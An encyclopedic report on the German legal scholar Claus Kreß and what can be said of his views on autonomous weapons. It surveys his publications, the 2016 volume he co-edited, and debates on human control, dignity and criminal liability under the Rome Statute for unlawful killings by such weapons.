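# Claus Kreß on autonomous weapons and international criminal law

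## Who Claus Kreß is and what he has published on autonomous weapons

Claus Kreß is a German legal scholar who holds the chair for German and international criminal law at the University of Cologne. In 2016 he and four colleagues edited *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy*, a leading early academic book on weapons that find and attack targets without a human operator. His own writing is mostly about the law on when states may use force and about international criminal law, under which courts punish individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. So far, no detailed statement by Kreß has been found on who should answer for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. His view cannot be inferred from the 2016 book, since the editor of an academic collection need not share its contributors' views.

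### Career

Kreß, born in 1966, has held the Cologne chair since 2004, according to KrimDok's library record *Kreß, Claus 1966-*. Earlier he worked on criminal and international law in the German Federal Ministry of Justice. *Claus Kress*, his author profile on the American legal website Just Security, says he has been a member of Germany's delegations to the negotiations on the International Criminal Court since 1998. That summer, a conference in Rome adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the Court and defines its crimes and rules of responsibility. At Cologne he also directs the Institute for International Peace and Security Law, and the university lists him as lecturer for the introductory course Criminal Law I in the winter of 2026/2027.

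In 2019 Kreß became a judge ad hoc, appointed for a single case, at the International Court of Justice in The Gambia v. Myanmar, which was brought under the Genocide Convention. Since 2021 he has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on the crime of aggression, roughly a leader's part in waging an illegal war. The Court renewed that appointment in October 2026, which Kreß also sees as a sign of solidarity, as Frank reported in *Kölner Völkerrechtler Claus Kreß erneut zum Sonderberater in Den Haag berufen*. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, had been removed in July 2026, and Kreß was relieved, according to Frank in *Chefankläger in Den Haag abgesetzt*.

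### The legal terms

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapons system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition covers some air defence systems and sentry guns already in service, but not a drone that a pilot steers by video link.

Recent cases come from Ukraine. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises an article by León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at that institute in The Hague. Two years earlier, a swarm of ten autonomous drones had killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, probably the first deaths of this kind. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. In a later case, a Russian drone that used an Nvidia chip for steering killed three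 civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Killing enemy combatants in war is generally lawful, so the question of whom a court could punish arises from the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

International law has two separate ways of responding to such a death, and Kreß's two offices illustrate them. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. It can establish state responsibility, the liability of a state for its own breaches of international law, and order that state to make reparation, but it cannot imprison anyone. The International Criminal Court tries individuals. In *Weltstrafjustiz* (2023), an interview for a German politics journal, Kreß stressed this difference. Asked whether courts had convicted any states, he replied that international law provides for the punishment of human beings only. Asked later which offence Russia might be responsible for, he corrected the question and spoke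 of the crimes that individual Russians might have committed.

He also explained where the second route came from. Gustave Moynier, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposed an international criminal court in 1872, after the Franco-Prussian War had shown that appeals to conscience did not secure respect for humanitarian rules. His proposal came to nothing, and only the trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War established that leaders, and not just the states they led, could be punished under international law. According to Kreß, the judges believed that without such punishment the basic rules would not guide conduct as much as one would wish. This deterrence argument explains why lawyers are troubled by the prospect of killings for which no individual can be punished, even where a state might still have to pay compensation.

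A crime consists of an act, with any consequences and circumstances the law specifies, and a mental element, which is the intent, knowledge or other state of mind the crime requires. A gunner who shells a bus knowing that it carries schoolchildren may cause the same deaths as one who honestly takes it for a troop carrier. They are blamed differently under criminal law because punishment is a judgment on what a person chose to do. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, but some crimes require more. Genocide requires the aim of destroying a protected group, at least in part, as such. By 2023, a United Nations commission had found grounds to suspect numerous war crimes but had not voiced any suspicion that Russia had committed genocide. Kreß thought this was probably because courts apply a strict standard to the aim of destroying a group.

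State responsibility requires a breach of an obligation through conduct attributable to the state. It generally does not require examining an individual's state of mind.

An accountability gap arises when a weapon causes unlawful harm and no human meets the conditions for punishment. For example, a commander might release a swarm of autonomous weapons over an area that, according to good intelligence, holds only enemy troops, and the software might mistake a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle. A court cannot try the swarm, the commander neither meant to kill a civilian nor knew it would happen, and the programmer wrote the code years earlier with no particular attack in mind. If the commander had sent the swarm to kill farmers, there would be no gap, because the swarm would simply be the means, as a rifle would have been. The debate is about the cases between these two and how often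 they will occur.

In a case like Zaporizhzhia, the main difficulty would be identifying a person with the required state of mind and then arresting them, rather than establishing the Court's jurisdiction. Ukraine accepted that jurisdiction in declarations of 2014 and 2015, the second open-ended, and Kreß pointed out that the Court can therefore pursue war crimes committed in Ukraine since the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

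Marxsen (2026) notes in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states have failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or to agree a convention on artificial intelligence in weapons. Debate now centres on "relevant human control", which Marxsen considers still too vaguely defined. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, examines what such control would involve under international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight a war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Its criteria include an understanding of the system, predictability, a real chance to intervene and the attribution of responsibility. Attributing responsibility is also a question for criminal law, in which Kreß is an authority.

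### The publication list

Kreß's own *List of Publications* (2024) has about 200 numbered entries as of January of that year, including 82 journal articles, 38 book chapters and 25 book reviews. Only one title mentions autonomous weapons. It belongs to a 410-page book from 2016, listed under edited works, that Kreß co-edited with Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck, Robin Geiß and Hin-Yan Liu. An earlier German version of the list, *Schrifttumsverzeichnis* (2023), also places the book under edited works.

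Kreß has written about the use of force throughout his career. His first monograph, in 1995, dealt with self-defence where a state is involved in violence by private persons, and a 2022 paper applied the ban on force to the war in Ukraine. He has published even more on the crime of aggression. He and Stefan Barriga edited the records of the negotiations on the crime in 2012 and a two-volume commentary of 1,583 pages in 2017. His article with Leonie von Holtzendorff on the 2010 Kampala compromise, in which states agreed on a definition of the crime, has appeared in nine languages. He has also written several articles on genocide and a section on it in a large commentary on German criminal law. He co-edits a loose-leaf collection of some 7,400 pages on how states cooperate with courts and with each other in criminal cases.

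The list seems unlikely to omit any substantial contribution on autonomous weapons from before 2024, since it includes even one-page editorials and exam problems for students, along with articles on the legal concept of waste and on Shakespeare's *Henry V* and the law of war. But a long commentary on another subject could contain a few paragraphs on new weapons that its title doesn't reveal.

The list shows that Kreß wrote an introduction to the aggression commentary he edited, as well as a chapter of more than 150 pages on the state's conduct. It also shows an introduction and a chapter by him for an edited volume on the Paris peace talks of 1919 and 1920. It shows nothing comparable for the 2016 book on autonomous weapons. Editing a book without writing for it is not unusual, and the list shows no chapter by him for a 2021 collection on necessity and proportionality either. But his work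 on the 2016 book left no separate text that could show his position.

Kreß has also worked on cyber warfare, the nearest other technological subject. He was one of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Michael Schmitt edited the manual, which the experts prepared at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The first edition concentrated on cyber warfare, and the second added the law that applies in peacetime. The experts spoke in a personal capacity but produced a collective text, so no single rule in it can safely be taken as Kreß's individual view. Cyber operations also differ from autonomous weapons, because a person may plan and direct every step of a cyber operation.

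A 23-page commentary on the German offence of using prohibited weapons deals more directly with weapons. The list also contains work on general questions of responsibility, such as a 2006 article on indirect perpetration, which means committing a crime through a person one controls. Neither title mentions autonomy or artificial intelligence.

### Lectures and interviews since 2024

The January 2024 list appears to be the newest public one. The fullest guide to the period since then is the news page of Kreß's institute. The University of Cologne's *Archive* runs from January 2023 to January 2026 and announces articles, lectures and broadcasts by Kreß and his staff. None of its headlines mention autonomous weapons or military artificial intelligence. The recurring subjects are Ukraine, Gaza, the immunity of state officials and the troubles of the International Criminal Court, including American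 sanctions against it. Kreß spoke about the sanctions on the radio in December 2025.

One entry comes close to the subject, a September 2024 interview with the broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. After pagers and radios had exploded across Lebanon, Kreß said the explosions were very problematic under international law. The devices were a novel weapon that struck wherever their carriers happened to be. They were not autonomous in the sense defined above, because people decided when to set them off and no software selected a target. The interview shows how Kreß applied existing law to a new method of attack, but it does not give his view on weapons that select their own targets.

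Kreß may well have mentioned artificial intelligence in one of these talks, since headlines don't cover everything a speaker says, but a sustained treatment would be harder to miss. His recent major texts are still about his older subject, the crime of aggression. In October 2025 he published an article on recent events concerning that crime, and a year later he gave the keynote at the Nuremberg Forum, in the courtroom of the 1945–46 trial. In *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment*, Kreß (2026) concedes that the charge of waging aggressive war was partly new, but argues that legal developments between the wars had given the German leaders sufficient warning. He also acknowledges that the breakthrough at Nuremberg meant letting the Soviet Union sit in judgment, although there were ample reasons to charge Stalin too, for attacks on Poland, the Baltic states and Finland.

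### A Cologne doctorate on autonomous weapons

Kreß is also linked to the subject through a doctoral student, Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican international lawyer who served on the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on artificial intelligence. She translated his 2022 paper on Ukraine into Spanish. *Jimena Viveros*, a profile by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), confirms that Kreß supervises her doctorate at Cologne, which she was still finishing in 2025. Biographies from the Dutch think tank HCSS and the OECD agree.

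Her thesis examines how artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons affect the law and policy of international peace and security, and it makes proposals for global governance. Its subject is close to Kreß's main field, the use of force, which suggests that he has had to engage with it in some depth as a supervisor. Viveros Álvarez had already written about responsibility in *Autonomous weapons systems: The Accountability Conundrum* (2021), a 108-page book from the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Pruneda Gross and González Martín (2021), not Kreß, wrote its prologue. A supervisor tests a candidate's argument but need not agree with it, so the book and the thesis are evidence of what Viveros Álvarez thinks, but only of Kreß's interest in the subject.

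## The 2016 book that Kreß co-edited

*Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy* grew out of a research workshop on 24 and 25 April 2014 at the European University Institute, near Florence. The Thyssen Foundation provided the core funding, and the institute added more. Cambridge University Press published the book in 2016, with fifteen chapters in seven parts. Its twenty authors came from robotics, law, philosophy and the sociology of science.

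The book's front matter lists Kreß among the contributors, but he is the only one of the five editors without a chapter. Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos wrote a chapter on risk, Liu wrote about types of responsibility, and Bhuta, Beck and Geiß wrote the conclusion.

Kreß's editorship suggests he thought the subject deserved a book. He may have helped choose the authors or commented on their drafts, but the acknowledgements contain only thanks to funders and staff, with no account of how the editors divided the work. He cannot have agreed with all the chapters, because they contradict each other. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti call autonomous weapons unlawful in their title, while Geoffrey Corn, in the preceding chapter, finds no legal reason to prohibit them. The conclusion is the closest thing to a joint editorial statement, but neither Kreß nor Liu signed it.

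### How much control a human should keep

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wanted to replace the division into autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with a scale of human supervision. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed combining the best of human and computer abilities, and used psychology to work out which decisions should stay with people. He restated the scale for United Nations delegates in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). It has five levels:

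1. A person deliberates about the target before starting an attack.
2. The program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The program picks a target and a person has to approve it.
4. The program picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a short time.
5. The program picks the target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the operator actually deliberates, and he rejects the other three. His reasons start from the distinction between fast, automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning, which takes attention and breaks down easily under stress. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and overlooks missing evidence. An operator using it might see a man firing a rifle and take him for a fighter, when a quick look around would show that he was shooting at a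 wolf hunting his goats.

This explains why Sharkey rejects level 3, where a human still has the final word. People tend to accept what a computer suggests, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight through a computer interface. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Level 4 adds time pressure and makes attack the default, whereas humanitarian law presumes in favour of protecting civilians. Sharkey's example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War, killing three airmen.

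The experiment is good evidence against treating an approval button as a safeguard. It does not show that a machine acting alone would do worse than one with a distracted supervisor, so the case against level 5 needs another premise. Sharkey supplies one in the 2016 chapter, where he argues that for the foreseeable future nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons will comply with humanitarian law, except perhaps in very narrow circumstances. He dismisses predictions that they will one day comply as arguments about a technology that no one yet knows how to build.

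Amoroso and Tamburrini, who each use the scale more flexibly, propose "if-then" rules that would set the required level of control for each use of a weapon, depending on the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019). A system defending a ship on the open sea could then face different requirements from one searching a town. Tamburrini also wrote a chapter for the book.

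### Human dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when he wrote the opening chapter. Heyns (2016), in *Living a dignified life and dying a dignified death*, starts by observing that the use of force has always been intensely personal. Someone was present and decided to strike. Remote-controlled drones allowed that person to be physically absent, but a human operator still decided. With autonomous weapons, humans would be psychologically absent too, because a computer would determine when to use force and against whom.

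Much of the opposition to these weapons rests on the prediction that they will make too many mistakes, and it would lose its basis if they became accurate enough. Heyns developed an argument that would still hold in that case in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He supposes that fully autonomous weapons clearly surpass human targeting and could save many lives, and argues that even then the rights to life and dignity forbid handing the decision over completely. He had applied the same reasoning to policing. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes his description of unmanned force in law enforcement as an "affront to human dignity".

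In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, the Düsseldorf philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) examines how much the concept of human dignity can support. He explains that it has been a formula for consensus since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Its content is open and it depends on no particular metaphysical theory, so even fierce adversaries can appeal to it. People also want it to serve as an absolute principle, beyond controversy, to which all other political ideas are subject. They have repeatedly extended it to meet new threats, including technological ones.

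This openness allows Heyns to extend dignity to machine killing, but it also lets his opponents accept the principle and deny that it applies. Amanda Sharkey (2018) counts Birnbacher's chapter among the criticisms of relying on dignity in this debate. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, draws on Birnbacher to define dignity as the essential value of human persons, and then criticises the dignity arguments one by one. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, an article in a journal on military ethics, objects that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and in agony, so concern for dignity might even favour an autonomous weapon if it killed more precisely and at once.

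The dispute is about whether dignity concerns what happens to the victim or who decides it. If only the victim's suffering matters, Heyns's argument fails once machines cause less of it than humans do. If the decision matters separately, he has to accept that keeping a human in charge may sometimes lead to more deaths. He accepts this, but readers who care mainly about the number of deaths have little reason to agree with him.

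### Whether the law requires a human decision in each attack

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, found both sides of this debate unsatisfying. Lieblich set out their alternative in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), a talk he gave that April at a United Nations expert meeting in Geneva. He observed that predictions of poor performance can always be answered with optimism about future technology. He also argued that those who reject the weapons whatever their results must prefer more deaths to fewer merely because a machine is involved, and that they invoke justice and due process without explaining why these apply in war.

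Lieblich and Benvenisti draw their explanation from administrative law, the law on how public authorities may use their powers. Older laws of war treated a conflict as a struggle between two collectives, in which civilians had to expect to suffer as part of the enemy. Today, they argue, most wars are between a state and an armed group, often in a territory without a functioning government. The attacking state decides the fate of individuals there and may be the only power able to protect them. Its position resembles a government's, so it should owe them some of the same duties.

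One of those duties is to exercise discretion. An official must consider each case in light of the law's purpose and the interests of those affected, and must not settle the outcome in advance. Lieblich argues that exercising discretion shows respect for the individual and, since nobody can foresee every complicated situation, leads to better decisions in the long run. He sees a trace of the duty in the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. On his reading, a commander and his subordinates must keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing.

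An autonomous weapon acts on algorithms written earlier. Unless it becomes capable of something like human reflection on its own reasoning, it cannot exercise discretion, and the state that deploys it has bound its own discretion in advance. Lieblich concludes that such a weapon must not make the final decision to kill. He also points to a 1995 European directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated data processing. If states will not let computers alone decide about their own citizens, he doubts that they may let computers decide about foreigners.

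He also anticipates several replies. Some lawyers say that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software, but he thinks that was the wrong time. The commander who launches the weapon could exercise discretion only if the weapon's behaviour were predictable, and a weapon that predictable would be too simple to meet the law's complex standards. Programming the machine to freeze in difficult situations does not help either, because recognising a difficult situation already takes discretion.

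Corn (2016), in *Managing the inevitability of 'taking the man out of the loop'*, describes a weapon that is hard to fit into this dilemma. The Phalanx gun on American warships fires at incoming missiles automatically and cannot tell a lawful target from a civilian one. It hardly needs to, because almost nothing but a missile will approach a ship low and fast at sea. Users can therefore operate a simple, predictable weapon lawfully if they choose the surroundings well. Lieblich also considers deserts and the open sea, but objects that someone must still notice when an enemy soldier is wounded or has surrendered. This objection applies to weapons aimed at people, but not to a gun that fires at missiles.

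The premise about modern war has also become harder to defend. Lieblich expected advanced armies to use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states, but much of the reported use has come from the war between Russia and Ukraine. The appeal to administrative law principles is an interpretation, and Lieblich concedes that humanitarian law does not refer to them directly. Armies rely on orders, which are meant to spare subordinates from weighing everything afresh. A soldier who sees that the target is a school must still hold fire, but this duty is narrower than an official's full discretion.

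### Corn's proposal to secure compliance before deployment

Corn, an American professor of military law, calls soldiers the original autonomous weapons, since they reason for themselves in battle and no training can guarantee that they will obey the law. States may nevertheless send them to fight, because training and responsible command create enough confidence that they will obey it. Corn would apply the same test to machines. The Phalanx passes, but most states think anti-personnel landmines fail because they cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

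A commander keeps shaping soldiers through training, orders and discipline after they join the unit, but has almost no such influence over an autonomous weapon and can only decide when to release it. Corn compares the weapon to a recruit who goes straight from basic training into combat. The important work must therefore happen before the weapon reaches the field, and Corn divides this work into three tasks. The military defines exactly what the weapon is for and where it may operate. The state sets compliance standards that every such weapon has to meet. Lawyers who understand the technology then carry out the review of new weapons required by Article 36 of the Additional Protocol. Corn notes that very few states have organised this review properly.

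Corn thinks the standard should be higher for a machine than for a soldier. Defects in human judgment can stay hidden until it is too late, as with Robert Bales, the American sergeant who carried out a massacre in Kandahar in 2012. Experts should be able to examine and debug software far more reliably. But Corn does not hold the machine to a higher standard in every respect. Infantry in close combat make split-second judgments about who is an enemy and have no time to weigh military gain against civilian harm in detail, so a robot doing their job would not need to be able to do so either.

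Corn supports this with criminal law. Under command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, including crimes he should have known would occur. Corn would extend this liability to officials who approve weapons, which he calls procurement responsibility. If a weapon's use later violated the laws of war, and the approval process was objectively inadequate, the official who signed the approval would be liable for the violation. Corn admits that current doctrine does not support this, because it requires command over subordinates, which procurement officials rarely have.

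His expectations of software are the weakest part of the proposal. Engineers can inspect a programmer's rules line by line, but a neural network trained on examples has no comparable list of rules to check. GIGA (2026), a policy paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies in Hamburg, raises a further difficulty. Lawyers can in principle review systems that learn only before deployment, but others could go on learning in the field, and the earlier review would then no longer describe the weapon in use. Corn's scheme could deal with this by refusing approval to weapons that keep learning, though he does not discuss them.

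Later papers have supported both sides. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is close to Corn in arguing that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and demand more of them than the rule on distinguishing civilians from fighters does. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a new argument against the weapons, which applies even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so a human being can show more restraint than the law requires. Lieblich and Benvenisti also value judgment in the individual case, but the new argument does not depend on treating war as a form of government.

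### Regulating risk

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, question how the debate had framed autonomous weapons. Military experts, computer scientists and lawyers were using substantially different definitions of autonomy. Many people discussed a machine that finds and attacks targets entirely alone while obeying every rule of humanitarian law, which Bhuta and Pantazopoulos call "a fantastic ideal type". They argue that if such a machine existed, the only remaining issue would be human dignity, on which reasonable people disagree. On any other question, a lawyer could only answer that the weapon is lawful if the engineers' claims are true.

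Bhuta and Pantazopoulos therefore ask whether international law already prescribes standards for designing, testing, verifying and authorising these weapons. Corn also concentrates on the period before deployment, but thinks a good enough review can reduce the uncertainty to an acceptable level, whereas Bhuta and Pantazopoulos think it affects even what people mean by autonomy. They warn that questions about testing and authorisation may expose deeper legal problems than the dispute over a ban.

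Bhuta still favours regulation. He told Fleming (2025), in the *Nature* interview *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, that a ban might look attractive but would be ineffective, because some states would refuse it and changes in technology could soon make it obsolete. He wants states to agree on rules for developing and using the weapons.

The concluding chapter, by Bhuta, Beck and Geiß, is titled *Present futures: concluding reflections and open questions on autonomous weapons systems*. The contributors had left major questions open, including whether existing law already forbids the weapons. Three other chapters, by Neha Jain, Liu and Pablo Kalmanovitz, deal with liability and responsibility.

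### Reception

John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Galway, published a three-page review of the book in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in 2017. The journal of the Association for Politics and the Life Sciences published a second review in 2018, so the book drew notice in ethics and political science as well as in law.

The strongest praise for the book comes from the University of Glasgow, where Geiß was a professor. The university's case study for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the book the first interdisciplinary collection of essays on its topic. The university had an interest in praising the book because it wanted credit for Geiß's influence on German and international policy. The case study lists the concluding chapter among the research behind that influence, but it attributes the effect on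 German policy mainly to a separate study that Geiß published in 2015.

### What has changed since 2016

The description at the front of the book calls autonomous weapons a phenomenon that "does not yet exist". This was true only of very advanced ones. Corn discusses the Phalanx and landmines as existing weapons that act on their own, and Fleming traces automatic targeting to 1943, when the United States first used a torpedo that homed on the sound of German submarines. These older weapons respond to a narrow signal in a limited setting, while the book was mainly about machines that would take over a soldier's judgment.

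Newer systems have come somewhat closer to that. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones that, according to Bhuta, followed preprogrammed instructions and relied on machine learning to select, identify and strike targets deep inside Russia. Together with the killings near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, this drone use makes Ukraine the best-documented setting so far.

GIGA goes further and reports heavy use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan, though its own list of examples is more cautious. The list classes two drones used in Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop, and the human's role in a South Korean sentry robot as unclear. It classes only two systems as fully outside human control once launched: the Israeli Harpy, a drone that attacks air defences, and an American cluster bomb whose parts seek the heat of vehicles.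 Both target military equipment rather than individual people. The paper thus shows that weapons with some autonomy are widespread, but not that machines in all these wars choose which people to kill.

Corn had suspected that commanders would hesitate to adopt such weapons, because modern armies depend on trust between officers and subordinates who understand what the commander wants. The reports from Ukraine are evidence against this, at least for drones. But drones replace shells or missiles more often than they replace soldiers, so his reasoning may still hold for robots that would replace soldiers in a unit.

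The treaty talks have moved more slowly. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By the time the book appeared, they had held three informal expert meetings and were due to decide that December whether to set up a formal group, as Sauer reported in *Stopping Killer Robots*. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. According to the politics blog Duck of Minerva, these were still the only international agreement on the weapons in 2022, despite hopes of a breakthrough that year.

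Other initiatives have produced only voluntary commitments. At a conference in The Hague in 2023, 57 countries endorsed a call for responsible military use of artificial intelligence, and the United States promoted its own political declaration. There was still no binding treaty in 2026, which GIGA blames on a lack of interest among the major powers, above all the United States and China. Bhuta was more hopeful in October 2025. He criticised the American government for rejecting constraints, but said that China, at least in its official statements, was urging a human-centred approach. He expected states to recognise a common interest in regulation.

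## Who can be punished when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

Without a treaty on autonomous weapons, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have to apply the general rules of the Rome Statute. Suppose a commander orders an operator to launch an autonomous munition against enemy vehicles in a contested town. The munition's software, which a programmer finished two years earlier, classifies a bus as a troop carrier. The munition hits the bus and kills the civilians on board.

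The obvious charge is the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that the accused had the required state of mind. How judges would apply these rules can only be predicted. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, wrote that no prosecutor had yet brought a case over a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon (Bo, in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, 2025).

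In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) separates easy cases, such as a programmer deliberately setting a munition to attack buses, from hard ones, in which nobody acts intentionally or recklessly but the weapon still does something that looks like a war crime.

### Who carried out the attack

Article 25 of the Statute limits the Court to natural persons, so the munition cannot be a defendant. The article covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, and people who order one. An order to attack military vehicles is not an order to attack civilians, so the commander's liability depends on whether she committed the crime herself, which is in doubt because she chose only the town and the software selected the bus.

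Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the attack is always the act of the weapon's user, whether the operator or the commander who decided to use it. A few criminal lawyers define an act in such physical terms that a robot's arm movement would count as one. The traditional theory defines an act as a bodily movement that a person wills, and even a surprising output from a learning system goes back to an algorithm that people set up. Gaeta regards the weapon as a tool. When a conventional weapon fails and hits civilians instead of its target, nobody doubts that the person who fired it carried out an attack, and she sees no reason to treat a software failure differently.

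Gaeta argues that the commander and the operator both directed an attack whose object was civilians, though a defence lawyer might reply that the commander directed hers only at troop carriers. Gaeta relies on the Elements of Crimes, the document that sets out what prosecutors at the Court must prove. It lists directing an attack and the civilian character of the target as separate elements, which would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at". On this reading, whether the two are guilty depends on what they knew.

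It also follows that the prosecutor does not need the rule on committing a crime through another person, which would not fit anyway because a munition is not a person. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says Gaeta treats autonomous weapons as "unwitting intermediaries" under the doctrine of indirect perpetration, but her essay does not propose this. Bo cites the essay for the view that it is unclear whose act an attack by an autonomous weapon is, but Gaeta raises that doubt to reject it.

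Gaeta thanks Kreß, Guido Acquaviva and Thomas Weigend for "detailed and prompt feedback" on an advanced draft, so Kreß had thought about this question closely enough to comment on it. The note does not record what he said, and the thanks do not show that he agreed, since academics regularly thank colleagues who disagree with them.

### What the commander knew

Article 30 defines the intent and knowledge that the Statute normally requires. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

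The commander meant to launch an attack, so she intended her conduct. But she did not know that the target was a civilian bus, which is a circumstance rather than part of her conduct. If she had good reason to trust the munition, the charge fails because she lacked that knowledge. It also fails for the operator if he knew no more than she did.

Now suppose she had read test reports in which the munition mistook one civilian bus in five for a military vehicle, and she knew that buses were still running in the town. She foresaw a serious risk that civilians would be hit and accepted it, but she did not know that this particular target was civilian. Lawyers call this recklessness or, in a related continental concept, *dolus eventualis*. On a strict reading of Article 30 that is not enough, and the Court would have to acquit her. If the reports had shown that the munition attacked nearly every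 bus it detected, judges could more easily find that she knew it would hit civilians in the ordinary course of events.

Another court might convict her on the one-in-five figure. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that it was enough that the attacker should have been aware that the victims were civilians. Gaeta reads this as requiring intent for the attack but only recklessness about who was being attacked. The Elements of Crimes require intent for both. The drafters disputed this point, which matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because users will often know that a system makes mistakes without knowing when it will make the next one.

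In a 2021 article that Gaeta quotes, Bo wrote that the Court must either interpret intentionally attacking civilians to include the most serious kinds of risk-taking, or accept that most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under the Rome Statute. The first option would cover the commander with the test reports. The objection is that it would put her in the same class as someone who set out to kill the passengers. Jens David Ohlin, an American criminal lawyer, has suggested a graduated scheme of offences, so that a court could convict the reckless commander of a less serious offence than the deliberate killer. That would answer the objection, but states would have to amend the Statute to introduce it.

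Gaeta argues that a commander who uses a system that has already hit the wrong targets might have intent under criminal law when it does so again, even if the commander did not want that result. This is plausible if the earlier errors were frequent and similar. One past mistake in different conditions would show only that the system can fail, as any weapon can.

The prosecutor could also charge a commander with launching an attack in the knowledge that it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. This crime does not require any wish to hit them. The charge would fit a commander who expected the munition to destroy several buses for the sake of one lorry, but the Statute provides for it only in wars between states, so it would not be available if the contested town were in a civil war.

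Error rates are also less informative than they look. Bo points out that states have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unlawful in itself, and that testers measure accuracy on a sample that may not resemble the next battlefield. A commander who had heard that the munition was 95 per cent accurate in desert trials would know little about how it would handle buses in a town. This uncertainty could help her defence because it makes knowledge harder to prove, but it is also a reason not to have used the weapon there.

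### The operator and the programmer

The operator may know more than the commander. If a video feed shows families boarding the bus and he launches the munition at it anyway, he commits the crime. If the munition is already in the air and he could abort the attack but doesn't, the prosecutor must base the case on the operator's failure to act. This charge is less certain because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Bo expects such cases to become typical, because people will increasingly supervise attacks rather than carry them out.

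An operator who supervises a weapon may also have too little time to learn about each target. Bo cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that identified people in Gaza as potential targets for humans to approve. According to one source in the report, staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to check that it was male. An operator who works this way may be careless about civilians without having the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

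The opposite danger is that courts will blame whoever was nearest. Studies of aviation accidents found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the United States, a court convicted a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. Gaeta explains that the driver still had a duty to watch the road. The comparison with a weapon's operator is limited, because negligence can be enough to convict someone for a fatal road accident but not for directing attacks against civilians.

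A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta argues that programmers usually work in peacetime with no particular war in mind. In her view, this rules out charging them with war crimes when the system merely fails. Bo disagrees in her chapter *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024). As Gaeta summarises it, Bo argues that programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with humanitarian law and behave after activation. Bo says they keep this control while someone else uses the weapon, so they could be responsible if they were able to understand and foresee the risk of a crime.

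Gaeta's objection applies most strongly to the programmer in the example, who finished work two years before the attack. It would be weaker for a programmer who rewrote the target list during the war for use in that town. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show what this person knew. Large programs contain millions of lines of code written by many people, and Crootof cites the observation that no one on such a team knows the whole program.

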